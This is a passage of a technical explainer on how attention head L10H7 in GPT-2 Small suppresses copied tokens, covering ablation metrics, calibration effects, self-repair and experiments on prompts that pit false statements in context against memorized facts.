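The 76.9% is compatible with a restricted head that suppresses only about half as strongly as the original, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error in the logits. If L10H7 lowers "love" from 3 to 2 in the earlier example with invented logits for "love", "war" and "peace", ablating the head restores the 3 and gives a divergence of 0.123. A restricted version that lowers "love" only half as far, to 2.5, gives a divergence of 0.031, so it scores 1 − 0.031/0.123, or 75%.

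Most of the shortfall comes from the restriction on output, which alone causes a drop of 18.9 percentage points. The suppression of related words probably contributes. When the head attends to "prisons" and lowers "prison", the restriction keeps only the part of the output that falls along the direction for "prisons". It also discards any case in which the head raises the token it attends to.

The attention restriction causes a drop of only 4.8 points, but it is fairly loose. In a text of 1,000 tokens, it keeps the contributions of 50 and leaves the head's original attention weights on them unchanged. The result shows that the tokens that matter to L10H7's effect are ones the model was already predicting, but not that the prediction alone determines how much attention each of them gets.

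McDougall and colleagues also ran the ablation on the other heads in layers 9 to 11. L10H7 had the highest score, as it should if the ablation measures copy suppression. But many other heads scored above 50% on the output or the attention restriction, so a score of 50% on one part of the test is not enough to identify a copy-suppression head. L10H7's lead over the other heads matters more than its percentage alone.

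Measured by loss instead, the restricted head preserves 82% of L10H7's net effect but only 45% of its absolute effect. The net figure averages the changes with their signs, so completions where the restricted head does too well can cancel those where it does too badly, whereas the absolute figure counts every deviation. L10H7 raises the loss on almost as many completions as it lowers it on, so many of these changes can cancel.

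McDougall and colleagues attribute the low absolute figure mainly to the many completions in which L10H7 is not very useful. In the 1% of completions with the largest changes in loss, the restricted head preserves 73.3% of the absolute effect. They also point out that KL divergence gives little weight to improbable tokens, so when the head changes the logit of a correct token with very low probability, the loss changes noticeably but the divergence barely changes. The attention restriction tends to remove such cases because it keeps only tokens that the model strongly predicts.

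Part of the gap between 76.9% and 45% probably also comes from how the two measures scale. For small changes, the absolute change in loss is proportional to the error in the logits, while KL divergence is proportional to the square of that error. A restricted head that changed the logits half as much as the full head would therefore score about 50% on the loss measure and about 75% on KL divergence. Copy suppression is the largest identified part of what L10H7 does on either measure, but "about half" is a better description of its size at individual positions than "about three quarters".

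### What directs the head's attention

The weights suggest that in step 2 the head attends to a token in proportion to how far the residual stream points along that token's unembedding direction, but this rule preserves only 25% of L10H7's effect, measured by KL divergence. McDougall and colleagues found this by recalculating the head's attention scores from that direction alone and leaving its output unrestricted. They write in their blog post that they had long been convinced the unembedding direction was the main input to the query. All their earlier tests had supported this, and only this intervention showed that it was wrong.

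Many of the failures involved proper nouns. The intact head's strongest attention was on a capitalised word nine times as often as the simplified head's was. McDougall and colleagues then let each token's score also depend on the directions of its variants, and fitted a scaling factor and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. On separate text, this version preserved 61% of the effect. Large errors remained in 57 of 6,000 cases, and in 39 of those the head's strongest attention was on a capitalised word. They take this as a sign that the simplified query was missing real cases of copy suppression, since nothing suggested that the head had another function there.

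The keys have a similar but milder problem. In the completions where L10H7 helped most, its two most attended tokens received 0.21 of its attention on average. When the researchers reduced each key to the context-free vector for its token, the median change in attention was −0.09. When they instead used a vector from a run in which each token could attend only to itself and the start of the text, the median change was −0.06. The layers between the first block and layer 10 therefore add something that the head uses, even without information from other words.

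The names task helps locate the source of the missing part of the query. McDougall and colleagues traced L10H7's stronger attention to "Mary" than to "John" to the outputs of two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9. They split each output into a part along Mary's unembedding direction and a part perpendicular to it. Both parts increased attention to "Mary", and the perpendicular part had a slightly larger effect. The name movers therefore send another signal besides the prediction, and the researchers do not know what it represents.

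More support for predicting a name also causes a negative head to attend more to that name, although the perpendicular signal contributes too. Adding extra amounts of L9H9's output to the stream that a negative head reads for its query made the head attend more to "Mary", and so did adding only the part of that output along Mary's unembedding direction.

A calculation with 141 names also supports this. For each name, McDougall and colleagues used the weights to calculate what a name mover would write if it copied that name, and how a later head's query would then rank all 141. The copied name had a median rank of first for both L10H7 and L11H10. The calculation used the name mover's full output, including the perpendicular part.

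In ordinary text, where removing one of the two parts of the query greatly reduced L10H7's attention, removing the other tended to do the same. If the head sometimes attended to words for an unrelated reason, many cases should depend on only one part, but McDougall and colleagues found few. They conclude that the head probably has no second, unrelated reason for attending. They can't yet predict how strongly it will act in a given context. For a sentence like "All's fair in love and", they can identify the word that L10H7 will suppress, but not how much the head will suppress it.

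### One mechanism on two tasks

Researchers usually name a head for what it does on the task where they found it, and these names can be unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a head in the small model Pythia-160M that earlier work on the names task had described as attending to the previous token. In 150 samples of varied text, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. The labels "negative name mover head" and "anti-induction head" likewise describe what a head does on one artificial task.

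Copy suppression would explain both. Suppose a text repeats a sequence of random tokens. During the second pass, induction heads in earlier layers detect the repetition and raise the logit of the token that came next the first time. By layer 10 the model is predicting a token that already appears in the text, which is the condition that activates L10H7. This head attends to the token's first occurrence and lowers its logit. L10H7 therefore appears to detect the repetition and lower the repeated token's logit in response, although other heads did the detecting. Wang and colleagues had already seen a hint of this in GPT-2 Small. When they ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once, the negative name mover heads also lowered the logit of the correct next token.

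McDougall and colleagues compared the two behaviours across heads from GPT-2, Pythia and other model families. They scored each head separately on how strongly it directly suppressed the correct name in the names task and the correct token in repeated random sequences. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated. They note in the preprint that L10H7 ranked above all other heads on both. When they ran their attention test on every head in GPT-2 Medium, the two that stood out most were among the three that most strongly suppressed the correct name.

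McDougall and colleagues fully analyzed only L10H7, so a correlation among heads that are positive on both tasks doesn't prove that they all use the mechanism found there. In a second comparison, the researchers replaced the names task with ordinary text, looking only at positions where the model's top prediction was a token already in the context. Some heads suppressed tokens in repeated random sequences but not in ordinary text, and others did the reverse.

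## Does copy suppression pick a winner or lower confidence?

L10H7 changes the top prediction in the proverb but only narrows Mary's lead in the names task, so single sentences can't show which effect is typical. McDougall and colleagues examined the head's effect on confidence more broadly in an appendix on entropy and calibration.

### Entropy and overconfidence

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

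H = −Σᵢ p(i) log p(i)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. McDougall and colleagues measured each head's contribution by computing the entropy of the model's final distribution before and after subtracting the head's output. Most heads lower the entropy, as one might expect, since the model has to narrow tens of thousands of tokens down to a few likely ones. L10H7 raises it and stands out more than any other head, while two other negative heads, L11H10 and L8H10, also have noticeable effects.

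Higher entropy means lower confidence, but it doesn't show whether the top token changed. With the earlier invented logits for "love", "war" and "peace" (3, 2 and 1), the entropy is 0.83. Lowering "love" by 1 ties it with "war" and raises the entropy to 1.02. Lowering "love" by 3 makes "war" the top token, with the same probability that "love" had at the start, so the entropy returns to 0.83. L10H7's overall effect on entropy therefore suggests that it narrows the top token's lead more often than it replaces one confident prediction with another, though it may do both.

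Confidence is only a problem when it exceeds accuracy. To compare the two, one groups a model's predictions by the probability it gave them and plots the share of each group that turned out to be right. A well-calibrated model produces a straight diagonal line, and an overconfident model's curve lies below it. McDougall and colleagues condensed this curve into one number. If f(p) is the curve's distance from the diagonal at probability p, and g(p) is the same distance for a model that is always completely certain, their measure amounts to

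overconfidence = ∫ f(p) g(p) dp / ∫ g(p)² dp

This gives 1 for a completely overconfident model, 0 for a perfectly calibrated one, and a negative number for an underconfident one. For each head, they calculated how much this number changes when they remove the head's direct effect, then reversed the sign to get the effect of having the head.

L10H7 stands out again, but the paper contradicts itself about whether the head raises or lowers overconfidence. The figure caption says that L10H7 decreases overconfidence and that most other heads increase it. The text says that removing the head's direct effect changes the model from net overconfident to net underconfident, which would mean the head had been adding to the model's overconfidence. McDougall and colleagues kept both statements in the version they published in 2024.

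The caption is probably right. L10H7 raises entropy, so removing it concentrates the model's probabilities, and nothing suggests that the model's accuracy improves to match. The text would agree with the caption if "over-confident" and "under-confident" were swapped. We can reasonably conclude that L10H7 reduces overconfidence, but not that this head alone determines whether GPT-2 Small is overconfident or underconfident overall.

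McDougall and colleagues also warn that these heads may form for some reason other than their effect on calibration. Reducing overconfidence does help a model, but if the heads form to suppress naive copying, "copy-suppression heads" would be a better name than "calibration heads".

The measurement can't distinguish these possibilities because it combines all kinds of predictions. A head that only lowered the probability of repeated words would improve the total as long as the model was overconfident about those words. So would a component that slightly lowered the probability of every leading token.

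### A toy copy-suppression head

A toy model with invented numbers illustrates how copy suppression affects competition between candidate tokens. It is not a published model of L10H7. Two candidate tokens, A and B, both occur earlier in the text, and the layers before the head give them logits of 3 and 2. The head's attention is the softmax of those logits, so it puts 0.73 on A and 0.27 on B. It then subtracts twice each token's attention from that token's logit. The table shows this case and two variations.

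| Case | Logits before | Amount subtracted | Logits after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3, 2 | 1.46, 0.54 | 1.54, 1.46 |
| B has more support | 3, 2.5 | 1.24, 0.76 | 1.76, 1.74 |
| C is not in the text | 3, 2, 2 | 1.46, 0.54, 0 | 1.54, 1.46, 2 |

When A and B are the only candidates, the head shrinks the gap between them from 1 to 0.08, and A stays just ahead. This looks like a correction for overconfidence.

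Raising B to 2.5 shows how the head differs from lateral inhibition. In the accumulator model, a stronger B pushes A down further. Here, the two tokens compete for the head's attention, and the head subtracts more from the token that gets more of it. A stronger B draws attention away from A, so the head subtracts 1.24 from A instead of 1.46.

Adding C changes the winner. The head has no earlier C to attend to, so C keeps its logit of 2 and finishes first. C would win even if its logit started at 1.6, below the other candidates. The head doesn't respond to C's strength, so it can change the winner without favouring the stronger candidate. "War" wins in the proverb for the same reason.

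For two tokens that both occur in the text, a short formula gives the result for any strength of suppression. If the gap between them is d, the difference in attention is tanh(d/2), and a head that subtracts k times its attention leaves a gap of

d − k tanh(d/2)

With k = 2, the gap shrinks but never reverses, since tanh(d/2) is always smaller than d/2. With k = 3, a gap of 1 becomes −0.39, so B overtakes A, but a gap of 3 only shrinks to 0.28. A strong enough head can therefore put the weaker of two repeated tokens ahead if the gap between them is small. The names task is roughly like the large-gap case, since "Mary" starts with a large lead and keeps part of it.

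The toy model leaves out several features of real heads. One is that attention heads often put much of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever it is. If the first token has an attention score of 4, the head subtracts only 0.49 from A, or 0.46 once B rises to 2.5. Support for B still reduces the suppression of A, but only slightly, because most of B's extra attention now comes from the first token.

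The toy model also treats every token as unrelated to the others, whereas L10H7 suppresses a word's variants too. Suppose A and B are "prison" and "prisons", and attending to one suppresses the other 0.52 times as much, the average cosine similarity that McDougall and colleagues found for such pairs. With the first token included, raising B then increases the total suppression of A from 0.58 to 0.61. Lateral inhibition would also increase it, but here the increase comes from the overlap between two forms of one word.

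The toy is also simplified in that only the logits direct its attention, whereas L10H7 also responds to the unidentified second signal from the name movers. If the components that support B also sent a signal that drew attention to A, suppression of A could rise with support for B. The arithmetic makes this unlikely for unrelated words but doesn't rule it out for GPT-2.

### Removing the name movers

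The toy example assumes that suppression depends on the model's prediction. Self-repair lets us test this in GPT-2 Small. If L10H7 suppresses "Mary" because the name movers have raised its logit, removing the name movers should make L10H7 suppress "Mary" less.

McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and compared what each later component contributed to Mary's lead before and after. If component c contributes x_c before the removal and y_c afterwards, its share of the repair is

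(y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

A negative head can repair damage by subtracting less. For example, if it contributes −2 to the correct name's lead before the name movers are removed and −0.5 afterwards, it restores 1.5 of the lost lead. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39% of the repair. McDougall and colleagues attribute almost all of this to copy suppression, because both heads attended about equally to the two names once they no longer received the name movers' usual output.

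Lateral inhibition between the names would have made the damage worse. In the accumulator model with β = 0.5, cutting A's input from 1.1 to 0.9 lets B rise from 0.60 to 0.73, and B then inhibits A more strongly. A falls by 0.27, more than the 0.2 cut in its input. L10H7 and L11H10 instead reduce the damage, because they suppress "Mary" less when "Mary" loses support.

Removing a head entirely can't show whether suppression follows the prediction gradually or switches off below some level. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) instead changed the name movers' signal in steps. They paired each sentence with a version that swaps the two names, which makes the other name the right answer. Then they set the outputs of L9H6 and L9H9 to values on the line between their outputs for the two versions. A parameter λ gives the position on this line, where 1 is the original output,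 −1 is the output from the partner sentence, and 0 is the midpoint, at which the two heads favour neither name.

At each step, they measured how much each later head contributed to the original answer's lead. They did this by replacing the head's output with the one from the partner sentence, where they had altered the name movers by the same amount. If suppression is proportional to the name movers' signal, the results should lie on a straight line:

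contribution = constant + γλ

A negative γ means the head works against the signal. L10H7 had a γ of −0.886, so its contribution to the lead fell by almost 0.9 as the name movers' signal went from neutral to full strength. This slope was seven times as steep as that of any other head tested. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at λ = 1, 0 and −1 and then checked them at the half steps. Of 40 averages, 38 lay within two standard errors of the line. Both exceptions were for L10H7 at λ = −0.5, so its response is nearly, but perhaps not exactly, proportional. When they pushed the signal well beyond −1, most heads' responses levelled off.

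L11H10's contribution fell and then rose as λ increased, so it at first seemed to be an exception. This happened because L11H10 receives much of the name movers' influence through L10H7, which was also responding. When Ahmad and colleagues set L10H7's output as well as the name movers' outputs, L11H10's response became nearly linear and its slope almost quadrupled, to −0.27. This supports the earlier explanation of why removing L11H10 has little effect while L10H7 is present.

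McDougall and colleagues found the same relationship in ordinary text. Ablating L10H7's indirect paths increased loss slightly, and leaving the path to L11H10 intact halved that increase, to 0.0008. Without that path, L11H10 would act as if nothing had suppressed the copied token yet, and would suppress it a second time. The same response is useful when L10H7 is removed entirely, because L11H10 then does part of the suppression that L10H7 would have done.

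These experiments changed the name movers' whole output, including the second signal, so they don't show that the prediction itself matters. The earlier finding is better evidence that it does, because the negative heads attend more to "Mary" even when researchers strengthen only the prediction of that name.

The proportional response also helps explain self-repair. L10H7 subtracts from a copied token's logit in every run, and it subtracts less when the copying heads write less, so nothing in the model has to detect that a head is missing and compensate for it.

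### Backup heads and other causes of repair

Much of the remaining repair in the names task comes from backup name mover heads, which copy names as the name movers do but contribute less in the intact model. McDougall and colleagues summarise the difference between the two kinds of head as follows, where T is the name that the name movers are predicting:

| Head type | Response when name movers predict T | Effect of attending to T |
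|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends more to T | Lowers T |
| Backup | Attends less to T | Raises T |

Negative heads and backup heads both restore some of Mary's lead after the name movers are removed. Negative heads attend less to "Mary" and subtract less from its logit, while backup heads attend more to "Mary" and add more.

The calculation with 141 names shows the same contrast. The copied name ranked first for the negative heads, but for three backup heads (L10H2, L10H10 and L11H2) its median rank was between 136 and 141, depending on which name mover copied it. The backup heads therefore seem to avoid a name that another head has already copied.

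However, the backup heads don't seem to do this in response to the prediction itself. Increasing the component of L9H9's output along Mary's unembedding direction did not reliably make them attend less to "Mary", and removing that component from their input had little effect on most of them. Something else in the name movers' output controls the backup heads.

Together, these forms of repair mask most of the damage. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed three name movers and found that the correct name's lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight known backup heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held these heads at their original outputs, the lead fell by another 0.57. That is about half of the increase in the heads' contribution, so other parts of the model must have made up for the rest. L11H10 may be one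 of them, since it would suppress the name less when the backup heads in layer 10 support the name less.

Gong and colleagues' method for finding backup heads would probably miss this kind of contribution, because it ranks heads by how much their effect on the output grows after the removal. A head like L10H7 helps because its effect shrinks, so it should rank low even if it accounts for a large share of the repair.

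The size of that share depends on how it is measured. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in layers 10 and 11 and found negative slopes for all of them, although three, including L11H10's, were not clearly different from zero. L10H7 accounts for 68% of the ten slopes' sum, while McDougall and colleagues reported 39% for both negative heads combined. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Ahmad and colleagues changed which name the name movers supported instead of removing the heads, and they counted effects that pass through later components.

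A model can also recover without any head changing its behaviour. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that normalisation alone can hide part of the damage. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head that agreed with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. The correct token's logit changes by

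Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the missing head contributed 0.5. If S is 2% larger than S′, the logit falls by only 0.21, because rescaling adds 0.29 to the remaining 14.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough.

Normalisation probably explains less of the repair in the names task. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisor at its original value, the backup heads retained about 80% of the increase in their effect. In four larger models judging whether statements were true or false, Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5% of the repair they examined to normalisation. But they swapped signals instead of deleting them, which does not necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream.

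Rushing and Nanda also found individual neurons that repair damage as L10H7 does. If a head adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. The neurons involved varied from text to text. When they removed one head in the small model Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

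On ordinary text, the amount of self-repair varied widely even for a single head, and the model sometimes did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues disagree, and argue that later components respond in proportion to a signal whether or not anyone has removed part of the model. In their four larger models, 68 of the 81 components they tested had a reliable positive or negative slope. Their explanation works well for L10H7, but they tested it on two narrow tasks, so it doesn't yet account for the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw in ordinary text.

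### The four tests on GPT-2 Small

Researchers have run parts of three of the four tests for distinguishing selection, calibration and a correction for copying.

| Test | Evidence on L10H7 and L11H10 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Which candidate do the heads lower most? | The correct name in the names task, which usually leads; in ordinary text, L10H7 mostly lowers predicted tokens that have already appeared | Calibration or correction of copying |
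| Does support for one candidate increase the suppression of another? | No direct test; support for a name increases the suppression of that same name | Not yet clear |
| Does the gap grow or shrink? | Mary's lead in the reduced circuit is about 3.10 with both heads and 4.07 without them | Calibration or correction of copying |
| Does removal change the top token? | "Mary" stays on top, but "love" replaces "war" | Correction of copying, or selection |

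In the names task, selection by inhibition does badly on the first and third tests, because the heads mainly lower the leading token and shrink its advantage. The evidence from ordinary text is less clear. When McDougall and colleagues classified completions as copy suppression, the repeated token had to be among the model's top ten predictions, but not necessarily first. If it is second, lowering it widens the leading token's advantage, as selection would. They did not report how often the repeated token ranked first, so L10H7 may lower the leading token less often in general than the names task suggests.

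It is harder to tell whether L10H7 corrects overconfidence in general or only copying, because a repeated token is often also the most likely one. None of these studies compares leading tokens that repeat an earlier word with equally strong ones that don't, which would help separate the two explanations. But a general correction is unlikely because L10H7 lowers the tokens it attends to and their variants. If the model is too confident in a completely new word, the head has little way to lower that word in particular. Better calibration is therefore best explained as a consequence of correcting copies.

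The second test is still the most useful to run. Ahmad and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but they strengthened one name's signal and weakened the other's at the same time, so their results don't show how support for one name alone affects the other. In the names task, the test would add support for "John" just before L10H7. If the toy model is right, the head should lower "Mary" slightly less. The change may be hard to detect, since in the version of the toy model that includes the first token, raising B's logit by 0.5 reduces the suppression of A by only 0.03.

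## Do these heads suppress a candidate because it is wrong?

L10H7 and L11H10 lower the correct answer in the names task, but on prompts that contain a false statement they lower a wrong one, so they appear to help the model get its facts right. An example is "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can repeat "Indonesian" from the text or recall "English" from training. A head may lower "Indonesian" because it is wrong or because the model is about to copy it.

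### Heads that seem to favour facts

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired every country with wrong capitals to make 62,992 prompts. One prompt contains the statement that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a question about Poland's capital. In Pythia-1.4B, they calculated how much each head added to the logit of the memorized capital relative to that of the capital in the prompt. They chose L15H7 as the "memory head" and multiplied its value vectors by a constant, which scales its entire output by the same factor.

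The unmodified model gave the remembered capital 43% of the time and the one in the text 26%. Multiplying the head's output by −0.7 changed those figures to 4% and 86%. The negative factor reverses the head's output, so the head now supported "London", which is a bigger change than only removing its support for "Warsaw". Strengthening the head raised the share of remembered answers only to 50%. The subtitle of a later paper, *To Copy or Not to Copy: Copying Is Easier to Induce Than Recall* (2026), describes this result well.

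Yu and colleagues' measure is a difference between two logits, so it can't show whether L15H7 raises "Warsaw" or lowers "London". They also broke down the head's W_OV matrix into its main output directions and found many geographical words, which suggests that the head deals with geography and not with truth in general. This doesn't show whether the head raises or lowers those words either, because the method can't tell a direction from its opposite. When they tried the same intervention on facts from many fields, it no longer worked. The model gave fewer remembered answers, fewer answers from the text, and more invalid ones.

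In GPT-2 Small, these heads clearly lower the false candidate's logit. For *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) built 10,000 prompts in the "Redefine" format from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs facts with false alternatives. The model ranked the false word above the correct one in 96% of them. The heads that raised the false word's logit most included the three name movers, so the same heads that copy "Mary" also copy "Indonesian". L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for about 70% of the attention heads' total contribution against the false word. Both attended to it and lowered its logit more than any other head, by 1.13 and 1.05, but gave the correct word no special support.

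Ablating both heads reduced correct answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Ortu and colleagues then strengthened each head by multiplying its attention weight from the last position to the false word by 5. They did this after the softmax, so the other weights stayed the same. Correct answers rose from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised correct answers from 30% to 50%.

However, the researchers chose which word to suppress by scaling only the attention to the false one. The result shows that these heads can suppress a word enough to change the answer, but not that they can distinguish false words from true ones.

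### Where the correct answers come from

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the GPT-2 experiment with a range of scaling factors. Correct answers among the 10,000 prompts rose from 412 without scaling to 5,032 at a factor of 5 and 5,274 at a factor of 10. When they scaled randomly chosen heads in the same layers by up to 10, the model mostly kept giving the false word, so the gain depends on which heads are scaled.

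The model could achieve much of the gain without recall, by copying the correct answer from the subject once the false one was suppressed. In 6,229 of the prompts, the correct answer is part of the subject. For example, a prompt might claim that another company makes Microsoft Office 2007, when the answer is "Microsoft". At a factor of 10, GPT-2 answered 71% of these prompts correctly, but only 23% of the others. Prompts with the answer in the subject accounted for about five in six of all the correct answers. When the subject didn't contain the answer, the model gave neither the true word nor the false one in 45% of cases.

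GPT-2 also failed to predict the correct answer to many of these prompts even without the false statements, although Ortu and colleagues had meant to exclude such cases. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reports that with the false statements removed, the correct word was the top prediction in only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. On a new set of 6,098 prompts where the correct word was the top prediction, a factor of 5 raised correct answers from 5% to 46%, so the original result doesn't depend on the faulty selection. But when Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the original prompts by topic, correct answers outnumbered false ones in only three groups: vehicles, computers and electronics, and internet and telecom. In the first two, almost every prompt is about which company makes a product, and the product's name usually begins with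 the company's.

Dotsinski and colleagues also turned the second sentence into a question, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". GPT-2 no longer had an identical sentence to complete, and it gave the correct word in 2,158 of 4,329 prompts without any intervention. Multiplying the two heads' attention by 5 cut false answers from 2,171 to 175, but correct answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. The remaining prompts, about 1,400, ended with some other word, as one would expect if the heads suppress the false word and the rest of the model determines what replaces it.

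### When the statement is true

In all of these prompts the repeated word is false, so a head that suppresses falsehoods would have the same effect as one that suppresses copies. To distinguish these explanations, Campregher and colleagues replaced each false word with the true one. The earlier example becomes "Redefine: The official language of Australia is English. The official language of Australia is". Strengthening L10H7 and L11H10 should make the model less likely to say "English" if these heads suppress copying, but should make little difference if they suppress words that the model considers false.

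The share of correct answers fell steadily as the factor increased. In GPT-2 it was below 90% at a factor of 5 and below 70% at a factor of 10. In Pythia-6.9B, strengthening the three heads from the earlier experiment by a factor of 10 also brought it below 70%, and most of the wrong answers were "the" or "also". These prompts contain no false alternative, and the text and the model's memory support the same word. The heads suppress that word anyway, which favours general copy suppression over selective suppression of falsehoods.

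The effect is smaller with true statements than with false ones, but copy suppression can explain that too. In the invented example below, the heads subtract 0.5 times the factor from the repeated word's logit. When the statement is false, "Indonesian" has a logit of 5 from copying before the heads act, "English" has 3 from memory, and "the" has 2. When the statement is true, copying and memory both support "English", so it starts at 6.

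| Factor | False statement (Indonesian, English, the) | True statement (English, the) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5, 3, 2 | 5.5, 2 |
| 5 | 2.5, 3, 2 | 3.5, 2 |
| 10 | 0, 3, 2 | 1, 2 |

At a factor of 5, the same suppression corrects the answer to the false statement and leaves the answer to the true one unchanged. At a factor of 10, it makes the answer to the true statement wrong. A head that suppresses regardless of whether the statement is true would therefore seem to improve the model's accuracy on a test of only false statements.

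General damage to the model is a less likely explanation for the fall. The fall had begun by the time the multiplier reached 5, and scaling random heads in GPT-2 by up to 10 did little, although Campregher and colleagues ran that comparison on the false statements. The unmodified heads must already give some attention to true words, because multiplying attention weights of zero would not have caused a fall.

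The heads might still attend more to false candidates than to true ones. Scaling the heads doesn't show how strongly they normally suppress each kind of word, so they may have a weak preference for suppressing falsehoods. Comparing the unmodified heads' direct effects on "English" and "Indonesian" would test this. Copy suppression suggests that L10H7 should suppress the true word at least as much as the false one, because L10H7 attends to words the model is already predicting, and the true word has support from both memory and the text.

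This test, like the earlier experiments, can't distinguish a correction for copying from a general correction for overconfidence, because the repeated word is usually the top candidate in both versions of the prompt.

### Wording and scaling

If the heads counteract copying, the scaling needed should depend on how strongly the prompt favors copying. Campregher and colleagues tested this by varying the form of the two sentences. The plain form is "iPhone was developed by Google", and the alternatives begin with "Consider iPhone. It" or "Many people know iPhone. It". The table shows how many of GPT-2's 10,000 answers were correct for four of the nine combinations.

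| False statement | Sentence to complete | Factor 0 | Factor 1 | Factor 5 | Factor 10 | Factor 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 65 | 412 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |
| "Consider" | "Consider" | 6 | 45 | 2,896 | 4,481 | 61 |
| "Consider" | Plain | 506 | 2,186 | 7,651 | 5,427 | 9 |
| "Many people know" | Plain | 451 | 1,928 | 6,988 | 3,817 | 2 |

The model copies more when the two sentences match, and a factor of 10 then gives the most correct answers. A factor of 5 is better when the sentences differ. This held for all nine combinations. Campregher and colleagues suggest that matching sentences trigger stronger copying, which takes more suppression to offset.

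Strengthening the heads by a factor of 100 nearly eliminates correct answers, because the change is so large that the model mostly produces words that are neither the true answer nor the false one. Even a factor of 10 can suppress the copied word so much that the model picks an unrelated word instead. Strengthening these heads is therefore not a reliable way to make a model more truthful.

Telling the model how to treat the statement made less difference. Campregher and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with openings such as "This is true" and "Pretend the following is true", and GPT-2's main heads kept supporting the same side, with only limited changes in strength. When Dotsinski and colleagues tried "Fact Check", correct answers fell from 5.0% to 3.4%, although the phrase might be expected to make the model more careful. Strengthening the two heads raised correct answers to 32% with "Fact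 Check", compared with 46% with "Redefine".

### Heads that change sides

The heads' contributions also depend on the kind of answer. Campregher and colleagues grouped answers into categories such as locations, languages and organisations. In GPT-2, the kind of answer affected the heads' contributions much more than the kind of subject did, though this comparison used only 124 prompts per group. The most influential heads contributed more in some groups than in others, but each favoured the same side in every group.

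Pythia-6.9B is less uniform. L20H18, the head that most strongly favours the correct word overall, matters for locations and languages but not much for organisations, while L21H7 does the reverse. L24H5 supports the false word when the answer is a location and the correct word when it is a language, which a head that detected falsehoods in general should not do. L24H5's average contribution to the false word's lead over the correct one is only 0.03 logits, but the standard deviation across prompts is 0.78, so ranking heads by their average would miss it.

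A head's role can also change when the facts stay the same. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) divides heads in the later layers into memory heads and context heads, and prunes one kind or the other to control which source the model uses. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) challenge this division in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*. They asked Gemma-2b about capitals after giving it a single false sentence, and found the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer. When a whole paragraph supported the false answer, removal lowered that probability for two of these heads. For one of the two, L9H3, the change in probability went from +0.13 to −0.17.

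Li and colleagues attribute such reversals to the input a head receives from earlier layers. Later components could also contribute by responding to the head's removal. Whatever the cause, the effect of removing a head on one kind of prompt does not reliably predict the effect on another.

Later work also shows that whether a model answers from the text or from memory depends heavily on the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models, without intervening on individual heads. In Qwen3-14B, rephrasing the question changed the share of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting about 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that repeated the statement from 29% to 93%. In several other models, that share fell. A head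 that seems to promote factual answers with one template may therefore have much less influence with another.

It is also unclear whether other models have such influential heads. Dotsinski and colleagues looked for them in Llama 3.1 8B. Fivefold strengthening of the two heads that most favoured the correct word raised correct answers only from 15% to 22%, and disabling the one head that strongly favoured the false word had a similarly small effect. The logit lens may have missed the important heads, or the function may be distributed across many heads.

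Some heads that favour facts may not work by copy suppression. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied two models that take both images and text. One example paired a picture of a wolf howling at the sun with the text "The wolf is howling at the". The word "sun" never appears in the text, so there is no earlier token for a head like L10H7 to find and suppress. In one of the models, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the heads that favoured the answer in the picture gave about 60% of their attention to the image, while those that favoured common knowledge ("moon") gave it less than 30%. In GPT-2, by contrast, both kinds of head attend mainly to the false word.

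## Can inhibition decide which candidate is produced?

L10H7 weakens GPT-2 Small's preference for "Mary" in the names task but doesn't reverse it. The S-Inhibition heads affect the answer much more. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' output with their output on sentences where the names had swapped roles, the model preferred "John". S-Inhibition heads do this mainly by changing where the name movers attend, so positions in the text compete for attention before the competition appears in the logits.

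### How the repeated name loses attention

Wang and colleagues traced the process backwards from the name movers. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it has four steps:

1. At the second "John", two kinds of head detect the repetition. Duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the word just after it.
2. At the final word, "to", four S-Inhibition heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) attend to the second "John", with an average attention of 0.51. They copy the information about the repetition to the final position.
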